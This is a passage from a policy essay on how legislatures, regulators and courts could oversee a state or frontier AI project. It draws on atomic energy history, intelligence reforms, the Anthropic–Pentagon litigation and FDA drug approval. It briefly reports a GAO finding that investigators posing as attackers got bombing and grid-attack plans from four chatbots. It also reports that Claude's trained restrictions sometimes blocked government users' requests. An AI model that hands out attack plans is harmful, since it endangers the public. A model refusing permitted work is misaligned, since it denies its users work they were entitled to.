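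The Commission had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work. From 1951, the Commission also had to submit certain plans, such as sharing secret data with another country, and wait 30 days before acting. The committee could use that time to block a plan, though threatening to do so was often enough. Congress could not give a committee this power today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes were unconstitutional.

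The committee's access to secrets also gave it power over the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington had served for 18 years on the committee that oversees the armed forces, but he learned how many atomic weapons they had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. Members who knew so little had no basis for challenging the Joint Committee's advice and usually followed it.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy made officials answer to elected politicians, but it seldom used its power to restrain the technology. Green and Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought its defining feature was a "positive sense of mission". They concluded that without the committee, the country would have spent less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. Some observers credit it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee also wanted the Atomic Energy Commission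 to move faster than the Commission itself did. In 1956, two committee members proposed making the Commission build six reactors of different designs. The Commission preferred to leave construction to private companies, and the bill narrowly failed.

The committee's membership may help explain this. Members could join without giving up another committee seat, so it could attract people already enthusiastic about atomic energy, and few left. They also influenced who ran the Commission. Before John McCone became its chairman in 1958, he had to assure the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

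### Promoting and regulating the same industry

Congress let companies own reactors in 1954, largely because it feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would take the lead in civilian nuclear power. The new Atomic Energy Act made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for making weapons, promoting a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from that industry. One commissioner, Willard Libby, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

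A dispute in 1956 showed how these jobs could conflict. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie. The Commission's panel of outside experts had doubts about its safety, but the Commission granted a construction permit anyway. The Joint Committee protested, and the next year Congress required the panel to review every power reactor and publish its advice. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, although nobody was hurt.

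This time the Joint Committee did act as a check. It was already in conflict with the Commission, because the committee's Democratic majority wanted the state to build more reactors and its chairman was feuding with the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss. Relations improved after Strauss left in 1958. The episode suggests that a committee examines an agency more closely when the two disagree about policy, even if the disagreement has little to do with safety.

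By the early 1970s, critics were attacking both the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for promoting the industry they were supposed to supervise. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) describes how Congress divided the Commission. From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated civilian reactors, while another agency, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977, took over research and development. The advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry" in 1976, and Congress abolished it the following year.

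The NRC (2014) maintains that separating the regulator from the promoter made American oversight credible. Devanney, in *conflict of interest yes please*, argues that the old Commission did both jobs well. He says reactors built in the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public, whereas the new regulator was responsible only for safety and had no reason to care about cost. Congress accepted part of this complaint in 2024 and told the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. But utilities were already cancelling reactors in 1974, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed, so the split cannot be the only reason for the industry's decline.

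The split also did not immediately change how officials thought. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC.

The split also left out nuclear weapons. The Energy Department continued to make them and to judge the safety of its own plants. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for these plants, but the board can only make recommendations, whereas the regulator of private reactors can shut them down.

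### The Church Committee

Congress supervised the intelligence agencies much less closely than it supervised atomic energy. A few senior members met CIA officials privately and seldom asked difficult questions. Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a joint committee for intelligence, and the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* notes that he offered the atomic committee as the model. The Senate rejected his proposal 59 to 27 in 1956. During the debate, Leverett Saltonstall, one of the senators who already supervised the CIA, said there were things he would rather not know.

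Outsiders exposed what the agencies had been doing. In March 1971, activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers. In December 1974, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied inside the United States on opponents of the Vietnam War. The Senate set up an investigation the next month under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho.

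By April 1976, the Church Committee had documented decades of abuse under presidents of both parties. The FBI had tried to break up lawful political groups and had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The CIA had opened and photographed more than 200,000 letters and plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. Three private telegraph companies had given the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams over about 30 years, so private ownership had not protected customers from the government.

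The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Congress gave both the right to be "fully and currently informed", copying the words of the 1946 Act. A 1978 law required a special court's approval for wiretaps in the United States aimed at foreign spies.

These reforms gave Congress far more information, but did not always let it act on it. In 2013, documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The intelligence committees already knew this, and one member, Senator Ron Wyden, had objected for years but could not tell the public why because the programme was classified. Congress ended that form of collection in 2015, after the leak had made a public debate possible.

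### Are governments lenient with governments?

A state AI project would also face regulators from the same government. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested how well such regulation works by comparing public and private facilities that provide the same service under the same rules. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The comparison adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations, state and local income.

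| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water violations that threaten health | About 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | About 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for violating air rules | About 1% less likely | No |
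| Fine for violating air rules | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are modest. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke some air rule in a typical year, and public ownership raised the chance by roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public facilities may also have harder jobs, such as serving places that private companies avoid, and the adjustments may not fully account for this. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against simplistic conclusions.

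The evidence that regulators are lenient is weaker, because only the difference in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the water result still counts because their data cover almost every large utility, but even complete data can contain a difference that arose by chance.

Their explanation for leniency would apply to AI as well. When a regulator fines a public utility, the people it is trying to protect pay the fine. Closing the utility is seldom realistic, since the public needs its water. A public manager may also need politicians' approval to raise money for repairs, and can ask the same politicians for an exemption. In the 1970s, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

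Earlier evidence from reactors and weapons plants suggested that outside scrutiny mattered more than ownership. Konisky and Teodoro's results complicate this, because ownership may affect how strict the overseers are. A government could hardly close its only AI project if the armed forces relied on it. For the same reason, it might hesitate to close a private developer that the armed forces could not replace.

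### Who does CAISSI answer to?

CAISSI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The department therefore promotes the AI industry while assessing its dangers, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power, although CAISSI cannot license anyone.

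CAISSI's position has become less secure. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), CAISSI hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs both. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Kornbluh compares this budget with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

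In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISSI. On 8 November, two former officials said CAISSI had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

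Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because a president can make companies take a small agency seriously but can also tell it to go easy on an ally or find fault with a company that has refused a military contract. CAISI no longer publishes its results, so outside researchers can no longer check them for signs of such pressure.

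### Laws in the states and in Europe

The California and New York laws cover only frontier models. The European Union's AI Act covers far more, but places special duties on developers of "general-purpose" models that could cause large-scale harm.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties? | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same companies | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
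| What must they do? | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model | Publish a similar plan and follow it | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and keep records for the regulator |
| When must they report a serious incident? | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| What is the largest penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
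| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act would partly override this group of state measures, which includes Illinois's SB 315. California's law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would earn $1 million in about ten minutes, while the European maximum would be $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. California's law mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, so its effect depends on whether customers, journalists and legislators respond. Kornbluh describes an expert report, commissioned by California's governor, that proposes going further by letting the state shut down a dangerous model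 and having licensed auditors monitor the largest developers continuously.

These governments depend on AI companies too. California relies heavily on income tax from well-paid technology workers, and the European Commission funds AI development while regulating it. Both laws also make exceptions for governments. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government, and the EU's Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government took over a frontier developer for military reasons, much of this oversight could stop applying to that developer.

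### Independent appointments and money

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by giving their leaders fixed terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. President Trump still dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Kornbluh reports that the Supreme Court has now let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. A new AI agency with the same structure would have little protection against a president who wanted different findings.

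Kornbluh also recommends giving an AI agency its own source of money, as Congress did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. This protects an agency from a hostile Congress but not from its own leader. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request its next payment.

Kornbluh also proposes that Congress write rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, which depends less on who runs the agency. Congress did this in 1984, when it barred companies from burying hazardous waste in the ground if the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards by certain dates. A law on AI could bar the largest developers from releasing new models if the government had not issued testing standards within a year. Developers would then want the agency to have enough staff to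 finish the standards. But Congress would have to write the default rule in advance, and AI might change a great deal before the rule applied.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

The 1974 split is a reason to move CAISSI out of the Commerce Department, but the White House would be a poor place for it because a president who has promised to keep America ahead in AI is also a promoter. A separate agency modeled on the NRC, as Senator-elect Adam Hamilton of Kansas has proposed, would follow the precedent more closely. Critics could reasonably raise Devanney's objection that a regulator responsible only for safety has little reason to count the benefits of a model it delays. Congress could address this by requiring the agency to weigh those benefits without making it responsible for the industry's growth.

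The FRONTIER Act would keep the regulator in the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put testing in the Energy Department, which Harris and Harris expected to oversee any national project. If such a project went ahead, the department would test its own models, much as it judges the safety of its own weapons plants. A separate tester would need a legal right to enter the project and stop it, a right Congress never gave the safety board for nuclear weapons sites.

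### Technical staff for the legislature

Legislators who lack expertise must rely on what companies and officials tell them. From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own scientific advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1984, the office published the physicist Ashton Carter's study of President Reagan's plan for a missile defence system in space. Carter, who had access to classified information, concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the study, but the office refused. Congress closed the office in 1995 to save about $22 million a year.

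Congress still has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. In November 2026, according to Kornbluh, the office reported that investigators posing as attackers had obtained workable plans for a bombing and an attack on the power grid from four leading chatbots, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators did not need CAISSI's permission to publish this, and the president could not order them to withhold it.

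Public chatbots are much easier to examine than a secret project. To test a state's unreleased models, congressional staff would need security clearances and access to the project's computers. They might then become too close to the people they were examining. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's nuclear submarine programme, and Symington was shocked by how much influence he had inside the Joint Committee, whose staff seemed closely allied with the submarines' supporters. Congress could rotate the staff and choose committee members who disagree about the project. It could also require a public summary of each serious finding, so that legislators who discovered a danger could discuss it without waiting for a leak.

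## What courts can and cannot stop

A member of Congress who objects to a president's order needs a majority to overturn it. A company or a citizen may need to persuade only one judge, but must have a legal claim, evidence and an injury that the court can still remedy. All three are harder to establish when the state is developing the technology in secret, or when the harm has not happened yet.

### Truman and the steel mills

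In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to do this. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers had considered its procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

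Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than the majority's. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation has the most power, and judges will rarely intervene. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the outcome is uncertain. A president who acts against Congress's wishes has the least power, and wins only if the Constitution gives the matter to the president alone. Jackson put Truman in this last category, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes.

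A president who seized a frontier developer without a new law would probably lose in court too. Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, although government lawyers could argue that letting a power lapse does not forbid its use. If Congress authorised the takeover, *Youngstown* would give the company little help.

Steel mills were also easy to give back. A court could order officials to return a data centre, but it could not easily make sure that they had deleted every copy of a model's weights.

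### What would the state have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, so Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would almost certainly fail in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and the same reasoning would probably cover model weights. The Court also held that owners cannot normally block a taking that Congress has authorised if they can sue for payment afterwards, so the duty to pay makes nationalisation expensive but doesn't prevent it.

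Courts usually award what a willing buyer would have paid on the day of the taking. That price is very uncertain for an AI developer whose value rests on future profits, because it depends on a growth rate that nobody can forecast to within a few percentage points. Suppose a company will earn $50 billion next year and investors want a 12% annual return. If profits then grow by 7% a year indefinitely, the company is worth 50 ÷ (0.12 − 0.07), or $1 trillion. With 2% growth it is worth $500 billion, and with 9.5% growth it is worth $2 trillion.

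A share price would help establish the value, but investors who expected a seizure might already have pushed it down. The government could also argue that a model it could lawfully have banned as too dangerous was worth very little.

The compensation a government owes also depends on what it takes. During the Second World War, the US Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the government refused to pay for the customers the owner lost. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court decided that the government owed some compensation for those customers because it had taken over the whole business. A government that took only an AI developer's weights and computers might argue that it owed nothing for the developer's lost customers.

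### Cases that secrecy can end

Under the state secrets privilege, the government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The Air Force had refused to give its accident report to the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash, and the justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it revealed poor maintenance, and the families found no military secrets in it. In 2005, a federal appeals court nevertheless declined to reopen the case.

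The state secrets privilege can end a case if the parties cannot argue it without the secret information. In 2010 an appeals court voted 6 to 5 to dismiss a suit by five men who accused Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, of helping the CIA fly them to places where interrogators tortured them. Jeppesen was a private company, so people harmed by an AI laboratory run by a contractor could lose their case in the same way.

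Secrecy also makes it hard to establish standing, which requires a real or imminent injury that the court can remedy. In February 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law by 5 votes to 4, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government was monitoring them. Snowden's leak four months later provided such proof for the telephone records programme, and in 2015 an appeals court found that programme illegal. People watched by a secret AI system might also need a leak before a judge would hear their case.

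### The two limits Anthropic kept

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government filed its whole record of the decision publicly and did not rely on secrecy, so judges could examine officials' reasons unusually closely.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic relaxed many of its rules for the military, including by allowing offensive cyber operations. It kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or switch it off. The Defense Department cleared the company for top-secret work while both limits were in force.

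In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth thought no supplier should have a veto over military operations. In January he made "any lawful use" the standard term for the department's AI contracts.

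On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it or designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

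Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, pointed out that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws at issue exclusively to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so a judge in California could hear only the rest of the dispute.

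### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the measures. Officials then had to prove that they would have taken the same measures without that criticism, and Lin found that they had not proved it. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had ordered the designation. In it, Michael complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

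Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential to national security. In April, officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. Michael's technical argument also changed. On 17 March, he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk of future updates. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that the company had no access to models already on military systems.

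The law Lin applied, section 3252 of the military code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks rather than open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth also had to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work, but his letters did not do so. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported his ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic.

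Anthropic lost one important claim. It cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that it had not shown this. Presidents have much more say over what agencies buy than over who owns steel mills like those in *Youngstown*. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's supply chain (No. 26-1049). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They applied a 2018 procurement law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny its function (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

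The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as roughly to control something skilfully. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic's good intentions did not matter, because the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote switch mattered little, since the department would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would train them.

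Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and Henderson thought this showed that Congress meant hostile, deceptive acts. Under that reading, a supplier that openly enforces limits in its contract is not manipulating anything. Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, raises a similar concern that ordinary licence terms could now get a company labelled a security risk.

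| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply-chain risk | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why did officials act? | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, officials should have given it before acting | Yes, notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
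| Result | The court set aside the first designation, most agencies' bans and the ban on contractors' other dealings | Claude stays out of the department's systems |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different definitions. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Civilian agencies can therefore use Claude again. Defence contractors can use it for unrelated work, but not in the systems they supply to the department.

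The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's refusal explains why the department wanted a different supplier, but not why a company that sold boots to the Army should have had to stop using Claude in its accounts office. Only the California court had to decide whether that wider ban was lawful, so it had stronger evidence of a wish to punish. But both courts were considering designations that Hegseth made on the same day, largely from the same memo, and they gave different accounts of his motive.

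Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to treat an honest supplier as a potential saboteur, and Henderson's reading seems better. The majority's reading would also let a defence secretary discourage the kind of refusal that can protect the public from an improper order.

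On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse predicted that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government can also appeal Lin's ruling.

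### Deference, expertise and speed

The D.C. Circuit judges were reluctant to overrule the military from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but required evidence that this company posed the risk they described.

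The judges also disagreed about how to treat a technology that nobody fully understands. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao and Katsas suggested that Claude's unpredictability, together with the department's distrust of Anthropic, might be enough reason to exclude it. Lin concluded that this could not be a reason for singling out Anthropic, because every supplier's model is a black box. A judge who cannot assess a model independently has to decide whose account of it to believe, and a judge who defers to the government will accept the government's account.

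Courts can act quickly, but they don't always. Lin suspended the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, whereas the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide, and the exclusion stayed in force throughout. The June directive against Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so only an emergency order could have affected it.

### Suing for damages

People who have been harmed can sue for money, but they will often fail if the US government built the technology. Congress lets people sue over many careless acts by officials, but not over policy choices. In 1984 a federal judge awarded damages in ten of 24 test cases about cancer near the Nevada nuclear test site, because officials had not properly warned people about the fallout. An appeals court reversed the awards in 1987, treating the decisions about warnings as policy choices. Congress created a compensation scheme three years later. A contractor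 that builds military equipment to the government's precise specifications can also escape liability under a 1988 Supreme Court decision.

A private developer has no such immunity unless Congress grants it. Victims must usually prove that the developer was careless or its product was defective, and that this caused their injury. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the developer could blame the criminals and the hospital's own security. Shops that lost a day's sales in the same attack might recover nothing, because courts seldom make a careless company compensate strangers who have lost only money.

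In one early case, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed either decision. Even a case that settles can force a company to hand over internal documents, as suits against tobacco companies did in the 1990s.

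### Stopping a company before it does harm

Before granting a permanent injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, a judge usually asks whether the injury is irreparable, whether money would be an inadequate remedy, which side would suffer more, and what is best for the public. Anthropic passed this test with evidence of frightened customers and suppressed speech, but a person who fears a future AI disaster has no such injury to show.

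In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a temporary injunction requires irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible. This standard works poorly for rare catastrophes. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of $20 billion in damage justified $60 million of tests, but a judge could reasonably call that damage unlikely and refuse to delay the release. *Winter* concerned naval sonar's effect on whales, and the justices thought the Navy's need for training outweighed the possible harm. A state AI project with a military purpose would have the same advantage.

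In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii over the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, which they feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An appeals court held in 2010 that they lacked standing, because their fear was speculative and the US government did not control the machine. A judge might be more receptive to a similar suit over AI, because many AI researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, whereas physicists had good reasons to dismiss the black hole danger, but the rule against speculative injuries would still apply.

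Opponents of a technology do better in court when an agency has to approve it. In 1984 a judge stopped University of California scientists from releasing genetically engineered bacteria in a field, because the National Institutes of Health had approved the trial without properly assessing its effects on the environment. The law behind that ruling applies to federal agencies, and no agency has to approve a new frontier model, so opponents of a model have no approval to challenge.

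### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

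The nonprofits rely on California's law against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It allows injunctions but not damages, and it can cover a practice that no other statute mentions. Since 2004, however, a private plaintiff must have already lost money or property because of the practice, so a future loss, even human extinction, is not enough. The nonprofits may be able to count money they have already spent responding to AI's dangers. In 2023 California's Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to do something similar in a case against an insurer, though the cost of the lawsuit itself does not count.

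They would next have to show that building frontier models is unfair. Some California courts weigh a practice's harm against its benefits, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy legislators have already adopted. The companies can reply that California's legislature considered catastrophic AI risk in 2025 and chose to require disclosure rather than halt development. Judges can also decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, such as whether to stop frontier AI.

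The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the danger is real, but they do not prove that any plaintiff has lost money. California's attorney general would not need to prove a loss, because public prosecutors can sue under the same law without one. Even then, an order would bind only the companies in the case, and the judge would have to decide whether halting five developers would make people safer while others, including those in China, carried on.

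## Mandatory testing before release, and who may refuse it

A person who sues to stop a dangerous product has to prove the danger. A law that requires testing before release can move the burden of proof to the maker, so that nobody may sell the product until the maker has shown that it is safe enough. The United States has such laws for new medicines and airliners but not for AI models, although the government took two AI models off the market in June 2026.

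A law requiring tests before release must settle who sets the standard, because a vague standard leaves the decision to whoever applies it. It must also settle who runs the tests. This is usually the maker, which knows the product and can pay, while the regulator checks the results. The law must say whether the maker has to prove safety or the regulator has to prove danger, since that determines whether the maker or the public loses when the evidence is unclear. Finally, it must say what happens if the regulator never decides. An understaffed agency will let dangerous products through if silence counts as approval, and will keep useful ones from people who need them if it counts as refusal.

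### How American drug approval began

In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a sweet-tasting poison, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. No law had required the company to test it. The next year Congress made companies send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Sales could begin after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended its review.

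That deadline could easily have let thalidomide onto the market. The company Merrell applied to sell the sedative in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the evidence was poor, and each time she asked for more, the 60 days started again. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected an estimated 10,000 children worldwide. But Merrell had already supplied it to about 20,000 Americans through their doctors, as an experimental drug, and at least 17 American children had birth defects as a result. The 1938 law barely regulated such trials.

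In 1962 Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred sales until the FDA had explicitly approved it. Congress also gave the FDA control over trials. Today a company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency stops it. Explicit approval is therefore required for sales, which might put millions of patients at risk, but not for starting a trial that puts a few volunteers at risk.

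### Harmful drugs approved and useful ones delayed

The FDA applied the 1962 standard to 3,443 products already on the market and found no good evidence that 1,051 of them worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the law also kept out good drugs. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. The law was probably not the only cause, because Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, though the decline was steeper in the United States.

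Beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, show how hard it is to judge a delay in approval. In 1981 the FDA approved the first beta blocker for heart attack survivors and estimated that it could save 7,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Critics pointed out that European doctors had used beta blockers for years, so the delay might have led to thousands of deaths. However, practolol, an early European beta blocker that the FDA had never approved, damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

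In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for setting target dates for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that the faster approvals gave patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved dangerous. One of those drugs was the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 after a six-month review. Its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

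Review deadlines may also have hurried some decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data.

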